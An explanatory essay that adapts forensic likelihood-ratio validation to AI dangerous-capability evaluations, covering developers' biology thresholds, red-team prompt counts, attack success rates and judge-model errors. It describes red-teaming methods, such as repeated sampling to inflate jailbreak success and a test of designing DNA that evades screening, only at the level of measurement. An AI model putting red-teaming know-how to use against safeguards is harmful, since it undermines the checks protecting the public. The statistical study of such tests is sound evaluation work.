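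A laboratory may validate a system in advance for conditions it expects to meet often, or run a new validation for a particular case. Morrison and colleagues say that the scientist should not use the system in the case if the validation results show it is poorly calibrated.

Different-speaker pairs are much easier to collect than same-speaker pairs, because every recording of one person can be paired with recordings of everyone else. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) lists a study that, like the running example, compared telephone calls with police interviews. The study had 111 same-speaker pairs and 9,720 different-speaker pairs. The second figure can mislead, though, because the same few voices appear in many of the pairs.

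### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

Validation produces a list of ratios for each type of pair. The usual way to summarise them is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over cases where the first proposition is true + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over cases where the second is true]

Here LR is the likelihood ratio. The penalty for each case is how surprised, in bits, someone would be to learn the truth after starting at even odds and updating on the ratio. After a ratio of 10, they give the first proposition a probability of 10/11, or 91%, and if it is true the penalty is 0.14. After a ratio of 0.5, they give it 33%, and if it is true the penalty is 1.58.

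Suppose a small validation gives ratios of 100, 10 and 0.5 for three same-speaker pairs, and 0.01, 0.1 and 2 for three different-speaker pairs. The ratios in the second set are the reciprocals of those in the first, so the penalties are the same.

| Same-speaker ratio | Different-speaker ratio | Penalty for each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.58 |

The mean penalty in each group is about 0.58, so Cllr is also about 0.58. The two misleading ratios, 0.5 and 2, account for about 91% of it, even though both are close to 1. If they had been 0.01 and 100, Cllr would have been about 2.3. That is much worse than the score of exactly 1 for a system that always gives a ratio of 1 and so provides no information.

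Cllr penalises two faults. A system may fail to separate the two kinds of pair, or it may separate them well but give ratios that are too high or too low. To distinguish them, analysts recalculate Cllr after adjusting the ratios to give the best possible calibration without changing their order. The recalculated value is the discrimination error, and the difference from the original Cllr is the calibration error. One study in van Lierop and colleagues' list, of 64 Chinese men, had a Cllr of 0.98, almost as bad as a useless system, but its discrimination error was only 0.43, so calibration error made up over half of the total. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) attributes 70% of the Cllr in a recent study of glass fragments to calibration error.

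### What counts as a good score?

Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on automated or partly automated likelihood-ratio systems to find out what Cllr values to expect. They found no clear pattern. Eighty reported Cllr, including 93% of those on speaker recognition, but none of those on DNA did. Values for glass, paint and similar materials were mostly below 0.4, and those for signatures were around 0.6. For speaker recognition, they ranged from below 0.01 to 0.98.

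Much of this variation probably comes from the test data. One face-comparison study used tests that European laboratories had set in different years, and its best Cllr ranged from 0.12 on the 2011 test to 1.66 on the 2020 test. Seen alone, the first figure would suggest that the technology is excellent, and the second that it is worse than useless. A system with a low Cllr on easy data is therefore not necessarily better than one with a higher Cllr on hard data.

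Shared test data make it much easier to compare systems. Several research groups have tested voice systems on a collection of recordings called forensic_eval_01, which imitates the conditions of a real case. The review lists eight results, from 0.21 to 0.67. Because the recordings are largely the same, most of that threefold range presumably comes from differences in the systems and how their users set them up. Van Lierop and colleagues recommend more public benchmarks of this kind.

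Morrison and colleagues argue that the only logical pass mark for Cllr is 1, because even a weak system provides some information if its Cllr is below 1. Three independent likelihood ratios of 3 multiply to 27, so a court that dismissed each one as too small would lose useful information.

This is right about weak evidence, but a Cllr below 1 does not show that a system is safe to use for every decision. A system could give a ratio of 10 for every same-speaker pair, 0.1 for 99 of 100 different-speaker pairs, and 1,000 for the remaining different-speaker pair. Its Cllr would be about 0.19, which looks very good, but its only ratio of 1,000 would be for a pair of different speakers. A court that would convict only on very strong evidence would do better to ignore this system. Brümmer and de Villiers (2011), in *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, explain that Cllr combines performance over all possible decision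 thresholds, and they recommend separately checking the thresholds that matter for the intended use.

### Tippett plots

A Tippett plot shows every likelihood ratio from the validation, so it reveals problems that a single average can hide. The horizontal axis shows the ratio on a logarithmic scale. One curve rises to the right and shows the share of same-speaker pairs with ratios at or below each value. The other rises to the left and shows the share of different-speaker pairs with ratios at or above each value.

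For the six ratios in the table above, both curves have a height of one third at a ratio of 1, because one of the three pairs in each group gave a misleading result. A better system's curves would be lower at that point and extend further on both sides. If both curves sit too far to the right, the system overstates the evidence that a pair comes from the same speaker. If they are too steep, its ratios are too close to 1.

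Morrison and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data from 50 same-speaker and 200 different-speaker pairs. The first system's curves are too steep and too far to the right, and its Cllr is 1.07. Calibrating its output corrects the curves and lowers Cllr to 0.70. A second system, also calibrated, better separates same-speaker from different-speaker pairs and has a Cllr of 0.31.

The plot is also a check on the case itself. If the validation ratios run from 1/1,000 to 100 and the ratio for the suspect's recording is 10,000, something has probably gone wrong. The reference speakers may come from the wrong population, for example, or their recordings may not match the conditions of the case.

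### Why laboratories limit extreme ratios

Extreme ratios depend on events that are rare under one of the propositions, and small datasets contain few or no such events. A scientist with 100 different-speaker pairs may have none that scored as high as the pair in the case. The denominator then comes from the assumed shape of the curve where there are no data. Morrison and Poh repeatedly fitted a standard model to simulated sets of ten same-speaker and ten different-speaker scores. The resulting ratios varied most where the evidence was strongest, and many greatly overstated its strength.

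One solution is to set an upper and a lower limit on the ratios that a system may report. The limits depend on how much harm one more misleading result would do. Suppose the validation included 99 different-speaker pairs, none with a ratio above 1,000. Someone who acts only on ratios above 1,000 must think that, given the prior odds and the harm from each kind of mistake, a false positive rate of 1% does ten times as much harm as missing every true match. One more different-speaker pair with a ratio above 1,000 would raise the observed rate to 1%. This person would then do better never to act on the system's results, so the validation is too small to support a ratio of 1,000.

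By the same arithmetic, the upper limit cannot exceed the number of different-speaker pairs plus one, which is 100 here. If half the same-speaker pairs had ratios below the limit, the limit would drop to about 50. Even these limits may allow ratios that are too extreme, because the calculation treats the pairs as independent. For example, ten people with two recordings each provide 90 different-speaker comparisons, but these all reuse the same ten voices.

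Morrison and Poh object that a fixed limit gives a score far beyond it the same ratio as one just past it. They propose moving all the ratios smoothly towards 1, and moving them further when there are fewer data. One way to do this is to add a few invented, uninformative data points before fitting the calibration model. They used the equivalent of five, a number they admit is arbitrary. Neither approach is always cautious. Moving a ratio from 1,000 to 100 protects a defendant from overstated evidence, but moving one from 1/1,000 to 1/100 weakens evidence in his favour.

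DNA laboratories also need limits on their likelihood ratios. If nobody in the database has a particular genetic variant, its estimated frequency is zero and the likelihood ratio becomes infinite. One option in the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance is to assume the variant was seen five times, which gives a frequency of 1.25% in a database of 200 people. Under the same guidance, laboratories should report any ratio above one billion only as more than one billion, although the calculated ratio for a full modern profile is at least about a thousand times higher.

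Brümmer and de Villiers recommend a test large enough to produce at least 30 errors of each kind. For a false-match rate of one in a billion, that would take about 30 billion comparisons between different people.

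## What do AI evaluators report now?

AI developers publish test scores and a verdict, but they rarely publish a rule for deriving the verdict from the scores. In the reports of autumn 2026, they rely mostly on expert judgement, supported by comparisons with human experts and earlier models. Calculating a likelihood ratio requires a different comparison, between results from models that have a dangerous capability and results from models that lack it.

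### What the thresholds describe

Most developers define a capability threshold by describing what someone could do with the model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. It notes that xAI and Magic rely more heavily on benchmark scores than most.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

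OpenAI and Google DeepMind set similar thresholds. In version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. Version 3.0 of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the level for weapons of mass destruction if its help to people with low to medium resources would add to expected harm "at severe scale".

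METR's comparison lists these versions as current in December 2025, but developers often revise their frameworks. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, lists changes to the thresholds for new weapons and for automated AI research. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database of company policies, the CB-2 threshold used to cover assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification.

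Even clarifying a threshold can change how much evidence a test result provides. A model might greatly speed up a team of experts without being able to replace any of them, so the same result could be strong evidence that it had crossed the old CB-2 threshold but weak evidence that it had crossed the new one.

### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would treat Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It explained the decision in the model's *System Card* (2026), the report it publishes with each new model. According to the card, Opus 5.5's results differed only modestly from those of Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company had assessed three weeks earlier, and Opus 5.5 shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The verdict on Opus 5.5 therefore depends heavily on the verdict on Mythos 5.1.

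Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes five kinds of automated biology test. For each, Anthropic set at least one "benchmark of notable capability", a level of performance it would consider worth noting. The table gives the main results.

| Test | Relevant threshold | Benchmark | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on acquiring a pathogen | CB-1 | 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
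| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | CB-1 | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | 75th percentile of human participants | Exceeded |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Score of a specialised protein model | Exceeded |

The RNA test had the best human comparison. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given it to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the best people in that market, although only one attempt at the prediction task beat the top human score.

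Mythos 5.1 thus passed a benchmark on both tests relevant to CB-2, but Anthropic decided it had not crossed the threshold. The company describes these tests as early indicators, "necessary but insufficient". A model that could replace a world-leading specialist would almost certainly pass them, so a failure would be strong evidence against CB-2. A pass is much weaker evidence if models without the capability usually pass too. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 performed similarly on the RNA prediction task, and Anthropic did not place either of them at CB-2. If it was right about those models, Mythos 5.1's pass is weak evidence that it reached CB-2. But Anthropic reached those earlier verdicts by judgement too, so they are not known answers like those a forensic laboratory uses in validation.

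The company therefore gave more weight to tests with people. In one red-teaming exercise, experts tried to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4. The biology experts' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. No expert has given any Anthropic model a 4, the rating for insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.

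That rating is so close to the definition of CB-2 that its absence is probably the most direct evidence in the card. The strength of this evidence depends on how often experts would give a 4 to a model at CB-2. Suppose six experts rated a model independently, and none would give a 4 to a model below CB-2. If each had a 30% chance of giving a 4 to a model at CB-2, six lower ratings would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.12. If the chance were only 10%, the ratio would be about 0.53, which is very weak evidence. Anthropic cannot measure that chance because it has no model known to be at CB-2.

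Another exercise seems to support the opposite conclusion. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams that included specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell specialists' plans from generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. This suggests that the model made up for much of the generalists' missing expertise. However, the specialists were not necessarily world leaders, and no team worked without the model.

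Anthropic reached its verdict by weighing all this against weaknesses it considered disqualifying. The model rarely produced new ideas, built on users' weak plans without challenging them, sometimes misreported papers' findings, and proposed experiments without accounting for the available staff and space. These are sensible reasons to doubt that it could replace a leading specialist. But Anthropic does not specify in the card how much the model would have to improve to change its verdict.

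Participants generally used an earlier version of the model that Anthropic had trained to refuse less, so that refusals would not hide its abilities. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version than in the released model, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. That is reasonable, because the verdict depends on those weaknesses.

### The same verdict again in November

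Anthropic again decided that CB-2 did not apply when it released Claude Mythos 5.2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the biology results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). No team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated, however, that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but wants to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". He also doubts that the method would reveal a sudden jump in advance. Comparing each model mainly with the previous one is a related problem, because modest improvements can add up to a large one. The graders' estimate rose by almost 80% in about seven weeks. Anthropic's list of disqualifying weaknesses offers some protection because it gives successive models a fairly stable standard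 to meet, but it works only if the company can tell when a weakness has gone.

### Crossed, not crossed, not ruled out, or treated as crossed

These biology verdicts take two forms. For CB-2, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, which is a claim about the model. For CB-1, it wrote that the model "may cross" the threshold and that it would treat the model as if it had. It also released Claude Sonnet 5.5 "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". Treating a model this way is a precautionary decision about safeguards, which a developer can make even if it thinks the model probably lacks the capability.

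A developer may also report that it cannot rule a capability out. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and released the model with stronger safeguards, according to a summary of its *System card*. Such a report means that the probability that the model has the capability is too high to ignore. Even 2.4% was too high in the earlier example, where a mistake would be very harmful.

OpenAI's assessment of its model Astra is a clear example of a "crossed" verdict. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that it did. With suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.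 OpenAI attributes the change to further evidence and evaluations. A likelihood ratio for the new results would have shown how much those two weeks of work added to the earlier evidence.

Readers can easily confuse these statements, especially in a list that gives only models and levels. "CB-1" beside a model's name may mean that the developer is convinced the model can help make a weapon, or that the developer assigned the level as a precaution. It would be a mistake to use a model given the level as a precaution as a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the capability.

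Readers also can't reliably infer the verdict from the safeguards. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, but it restricted access to some of the model's biology research capabilities more than it required for weaker CB-1 models. In a test of running covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and the targets were simulated people.

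### When a forecast enters the verdict

A verdict can involve much besides test results, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. Under the company's policy in September 2026, the threshold would be met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerated AI progress.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 met neither condition, mainly because, in its employees' experience, the model did not seem close to replacing them. The company also saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. It had stopped running many of its older automated tests of AI research because recent models had beaten the best human scores on them.

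METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 later that month on five tasks over ten business days. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR said it was gathering evidence, not trying to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. This is close to the division of labour many forensic scientists want between expert and court. However, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

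Mowshowitz reports that by early November, METR had estimated that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially as much as 3. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the threshold covers both expected and observed acceleration.

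The next day, Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic for deciding in the Mythos 5.2 system card that the threshold did not apply. The card and the filing may be consistent if the card concerned that model and the filing concerned the future. But someone who learned only that Anthropic had met the threshold might assume that a model had done much better on a test, whereas the filing's explanation suggests that the reason was a forecast. Reporting the test evidence as a likelihood ratio would have kept it separate from the forecast, which Anthropic could still have acted on.

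### Why developers rely on overall judgement

Developers have good reasons not to judge a model's danger by a test score alone. Anthropic argues that automated tests cover a limited set of skills and may miss general improvements that make biological research more productive. The tests may also overstate the danger, because specialists design them to draw out a model's best performance, which even experienced researchers struggle to get in ordinary work.

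Automated scoring can also fail. In the DNA-screening test, it may reject some approaches that could work and accept some designs that would not produce a functioning virus. A fixed pass mark would make the test's verdict more precise but no more accurate. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

Microsoft gives a broader reason for using qualitative thresholds in its Frontier Governance Framework, quoted in METR's comparison, which is that they offer "important flexibility" while the understanding of AI risks is still developing. Anthropic moved in the same direction in February 2026, when it adopted a version of its policy that puts less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on overall risk, according to *Section 2*, part of a set of online notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

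These arguments justify using judgement, but not leaving the reasoning behind it unstated. Before testing, a developer could write down which findings would change its conclusion, and afterwards explain which ones mattered most. Writing this down in advance would also make it harder for the developer to discount a high score after seeing it.

### Can readers follow the reasoning?

In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that companies usually fail to explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety.

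His clearest example is OpenAI's biology assessment of its model o3. On one of the four tests OpenAI reported, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test was nearing its ceiling, and on the other three it equalled or beat the human experts. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and a reader could not tell what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. OpenAI may have been right, since answering questions is different from guiding a novice through laboratory work.

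DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human performance. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but as Stein-Perlman points out, a model can be weaker than another and still be dangerous. The same caution applies to the verdict on Opus 5.5, whose similarity to Mythos 5.1 is reassuring only if Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold.

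Stein-Perlman also doubts many of the scores, because poor elicitation can hide what a model can do. On one set of AI-research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from a version of Claude Sonnet, while METR had got 0.51 from the same version. DeepMind raised another model's score from about 0.15 to 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. Both DeepMind figures may be correct measures of different things, but readers could get very different impressions of the model depending on which one is reported.

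The Mythos 5.1 card addresses some of this criticism. It explains why each CB-2 test matters, gives human results for the RNA task and lists the weaknesses that the verdict is based on. But Mowshowitz asked almost the same question about Mythos 5.2 that Stein-Perlman had asked about models released more than a year earlier.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard that would answer much of it. They developed the standard with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and limited the first version to chemical and biological benchmarks. It asks a developer to report, among other things:

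- which capability and threat the test concerns, and which results would rule the capability in or out;
- how the developer wrote and graded the questions, with an example;
- which version of the model it tested, with which safeguards and what elicitation;
- the average and best scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs;
- how people performed on the same test, or why a human comparison was unsuitable;
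- what evidence would prove the overall conclusion wrong, and whether the developer had registered that condition in advance.

Developers should also describe notable disagreements about the results and say how long they had to interpret the results before release. Some details could help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving those out of the public report, showing them to an independent body, and publishing a statement from that body.

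STREAM covers the quality of the report, not of the test. A developer could satisfy every item with a weak test, though readers would find the weakness more easily. The checklist also does not include a likelihood ratio. It covers which results would rule a capability in or out, but not how often models with and without the capability would produce the result the developer obtained.

### Why a rank or a trend is not a likelihood ratio

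Some reports compare a model with other models instead of using a threshold. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). The figure was about an hour in March 2025.

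The research group Epoch AI made a similar comparison in its June report *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anthropic measures general capability with its own version of an Epoch index. On this index, Mythos 5.1 scored about 162 (95% confidence interval 158 to 169), above the long-term trend but roughly in line with models since Mythos Preview.

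Such comparisons carry more information than "crossed" or "not crossed" because they use a common scale, show how fast models are improving and reveal unusual jumps. But evaluators cannot tell from a model's position where danger begins, because even the best model may be far below a threshold, or the tenth best may already be above it.

New flagship models usually outscore every earlier model. Suppose that 95% of those with a certain dangerous capability do so, as do 90% of those without it. A record score would then have a likelihood ratio of 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, making it almost worthless as evidence of that capability.

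An unusual departure from a trend may be more informative, but evaluators have to consider what else could have caused it. *Overview*, from the same online notes on Mythos Preview, reports that capability growth accelerated by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where Anthropic placed the bend in the trend. Anthropic attributed the change to advances by human researchers, not to AI doing the research. To know how strongly the bend supports AI-driven acceleration, evaluators would also need to know how probable such a bend is when people alone do the research.

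Anthropic's biology assessment of Mythos 5.1 does not contain a likelihood ratio. Another developer or a government institute may have published a capability result in that form, but the practice is not part of the STREAM standard. Some published figures look similar to likelihood ratios. For example, the biology study that CSIS cites found a 4.7-fold increase in odds for people with AI help compared with people without it. That figure measures the size of an effect, not how strongly the study supports a claim about the model. A large study that found a modest effect could provide stronger evidence that a model helps at all than a small study that found a dramatic one.

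## How can an evaluation result be turned into a likelihood ratio?

An evaluator can calculate a likelihood ratio from a pass-or-fail verdict, a graded score, or a count of how often something happened in repeated trials. For verdicts and scores, the evaluator estimates the probability of the result under each proposition by testing models for which the true proposition is known. For counts, the evaluator can also assume a rate under each proposition and use it to calculate the probability of the observed count. This is convenient, but the ratio then depends heavily on the assumed rates.

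### A pass or a fail

A pass-or-fail verdict can be turned into a likelihood ratio once someone has measured the test's error rates. In the earlier example, 80% of capable models and 10% of the others tested positive, so a positive result had a likelihood ratio of 8.

In practice, an evaluator would have to estimate those percentages, probably from few models. Suppose a test is positive for 8 of 10 models with the capability and for none of 10 without it. Dividing 80% by 0% gives an infinite ratio, but 20 models are too few to support that conclusion. One standard remedy is to add one imaginary positive result and one imaginary negative result to each group. The shares of positives become 9 of 12 and 1 of 12, and the likelihood ratio for a positive result is 9.

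A pass-or-fail verdict also leaves out how well the model did. Suppose that models with the capability average 60 points on a test and models without it average 40, that both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and that the pass mark is 50. About 84% of the first group and 16% of the second will pass, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 5.3. But a score of 51 is only 1.2 times as probable for a model with the capability as for one without it, while a score of 80 is about 400 times as probable. Few evaluators would have enough data to defend a ratio as high as 400, but someone who is told only that a model passed has to treat the two scores alike.

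### A graded score

Hughes (2008), in *Notes on the mathematical basis of the UK Non-Native Organism Risk Assessment*, works through a likelihood ratio for a graded score. The UK scheme rates the danger that imported species pose to native wildlife. In one experiment behind the scheme, assessors scored 40 species from 0 to 4 on a single component of risk. Judgements made without those scores had established that 25 of the species were threats and 15 were not.

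Of the 25 threats, 14 (56%) got the top score, as did 6 of the 15 non-threats (40%), so the likelihood ratio for the top score is 56 ÷ 40, or 1.4. The other 44% of threats and 60% of non-threats got lower scores, for a ratio of 0.73. The available data did not separate the lower scores, so a species that scored 0 gets the same ratio as one that scored 3.

These ratios are close to 1. For a new species with a 50% prior probability of being a threat, the top score raises the probability to 58% and a lower score reduces it to 42%. If the new species came from a group with the same share of threats as the original 40, the prior would be 62.5%, and even a lower score would leave a 55% probability that it is a threat. With so few species, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio of 1.4 runs from 0.7 to 2.8, so the top score may not be evidence of a threat at all.

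Several scores that are each weak evidence can be stronger evidence together. If a species got the top score on seven independent components, each with a ratio of 1.4, multiplying the ratios would give a combined ratio of about 10.5. Hughes says the ratios apply only to new species of the same general kind as the original 40.

In a second experiment, Holt and colleagues, whose method Hughes criticises, had seven scores for each species but no record of which species were truly threats. They assigned their own odds to the scores, multiplied the odds together and converted the product into a "probability" of threat. One species came out at 72% with a multiplier of about 2.6 for each high score, but a multiplier of 5 would have made it 83%. The data give no reason to prefer either multiplier, because they do not connect scores with actual threats.

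Biology experts' ratings of Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same limitation. Finding AI models to serve as the 25 threats and 15 non-threats is a separate problem.

### A count of harmful outputs

Many evaluators send a model a long list of dangerous requests and count the harmful replies. Bandana Kaur derives the likelihood ratio for such a count in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Let q1 be the probability that a single trial produces a harmful output if the riskier proposition is true, and q0 the probability if the safer one is true. A trial then produces nothing harmful with probability 1 − q1 or 1 − q0. If the trials are independent, these probabilities multiply, so the ratio for n trials without a harmful output is

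likelihood ratio = [(1 − q1) ÷ (1 − q0)]ⁿ

Kaur applies this to a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public collection of harmful requests. The riskier proposition is that the model responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 1,000, and the safer one is that it does so for 1 in 2,000. A model with the higher rate would give no harmful responses in the whole test 59% of the time, and a model with the lower rate 77% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a test with no harmful responses is therefore 0.59 divided by 0.77, or about 0.77. That result would lower the probability of the higher rate from 10% to 7.9%, a small change for a test of this size.

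A more thorough method can provide much more evidence in a single trial. Suppose a team of experts spends several days trying to get a dangerous output from a model, and this campaign succeeds against 90% of models for which the riskier proposition is true and 10% of the others. A failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11, which would reduce the earlier 10% probability to 1.2%. The earlier test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence. Kaur chose the campaign's rates for illustration, and nobody has measured them for a real campaign.

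For ordinary prompt lists, the number needed grows as harm gets rarer. If the safer rate is half the riskier one, a clean run that cuts the odds tenfold takes about 4.6 ÷ q1 prompts:

| Riskier harm rate | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,514 |

AdvBench is large enough for only the first row. Kaur concludes that prompt lists can provide good evidence about common kinds of harm, but that developers should look for other evidence about very rare ones instead of enlarging the lists. The catastrophic outputs that worry people most may be too rare for prompt lists to be useful, but nobody knows how rare they are.

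An evaluator can also use a clean run to set an upper limit on the harm rate, without choosing propositions. If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful outputs, the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

That limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar collection, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests from chatbot users and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. The real requests came mostly from ordinary use, so the test prompts may still be close to what attackers would write.

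### Why a high attack success rate is not enough

Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of their attempts that produced a harmful output. Even if a method succeeds 90% of the time, its value as evidence depends on how often it also succeeds against acceptably safe models.

| Success rate if riskier proposition is true | Success rate if safer proposition is true | Ratio for a success | Ratio for a failure |
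|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, neither result is evidence of anything. Even in the second row, five consecutive independent failures have a combined ratio of 0.13, which is slightly weaker evidence than one failure in the first row.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found several ways that an attack can be counted as successful against a safe model. For example, some supposedly harmful requests are innocent. One published set of 160 prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and in its section on political activities, only 1 of 10 prompts clearly asked for something that broke OpenAI's rules. A safe model should answer most of those, and each answer would count as a successful attack.

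Repetition raises the rate too. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent attempts will succeed about 98% of the time. One method's reported success rate of 89% was based on 392 replies per prompt, while the rival method in the comparison scored 31% with one reply per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent the 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no special attack and with the randomness of its replies turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful.

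The scoring can also be wrong. Testers often use another AI model to judge whether each reply is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two hypothetical models that both respond harmfully half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but its mistakes are mostly missed harmful replies for one model and mostly false alarms for the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

Such mistakes matter most when harm is rare. Suppose the true rate of harmful replies is 0.1% under the riskier proposition and 0.05% under the safer one, and the judge catches every harmful reply but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag about 1.10% of replies under the riskier proposition and 1.05% under the safer one. A flagged reply then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, compared with 2 for a reply confirmed as harmful. Having experts check the flagged replies would recover most of the difference.

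### Can a clean run outweigh a failure?

Kaur claims that if harm is common enough, a clean run is evidence "outweighing a single reproduced failure". At a harm rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as many bits of evidence as one harmful output.

The calculation is correct, but the wording could easily mislead. The ratio for exactly one harmful output in n trials is

likelihood ratio = (q1 ÷ q0) × [(1 − q1) ÷ (1 − q0)]ⁿ⁻¹

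At rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07 for a clean run of 520 and 0.15 for a run with one harmful output. Both results favour the safer proposition, the clean run more strongly. A model with the higher rate would produce 5.2 harmful outputs on average and a model with the lower rate 2.6, so one is fewer than expected at either rate. Three harmful outputs would still slightly favour the safer proposition, and it would take at least four to favour the riskier one.

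Kaur acknowledges later in the paper that a single failure can favour the safer proposition, and says this begins at a riskier rate of about 0.27% for 520 prompts when the safer rate is half as high. Below that, a single failure is evidence of danger, and below about 0.13% it is stronger evidence than a clean run. The claim is therefore true in its natural sense only between those two rates, where a clean run is stronger evidence of safety than a single failure is of danger.

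The answer also depends on the safer rate, as the last two rows show:

| Riskier and safer harm rates | Average harmful outputs in 520 prompts | Ratio for none | Ratio for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 5.2 and 2.6 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 1.04 and 0.52 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.52 and 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% and 0.001% | 0.52 and 0.005 | 0.60 | 60 |

One harmful output in 520 is evidence for safety in the first row, almost neutral in the second and third, and strong evidence of danger in the fourth. Kaur sets the safer rate at half the riskier one because developers commonly claim to have halved a model's harm rate. That suits a comparison between an old model and a new one. For a decision about release, the safer rate should be one that people would accept, and for help with biological weapons there is little reason to think that would be half of an unacceptable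 rate.

A developer with one embarrassing output could therefore choose 1% and 0.5% after seeing it and report a ratio of 0.15 in its own favour.

The same problem affects tests of what a model can do. Claude Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts at the simulated network attack give a likelihood ratio of about 2 if the propositions being compared are success rates of 50% and 10%, and about 2,400 if they are success rates of 30% and 1%.

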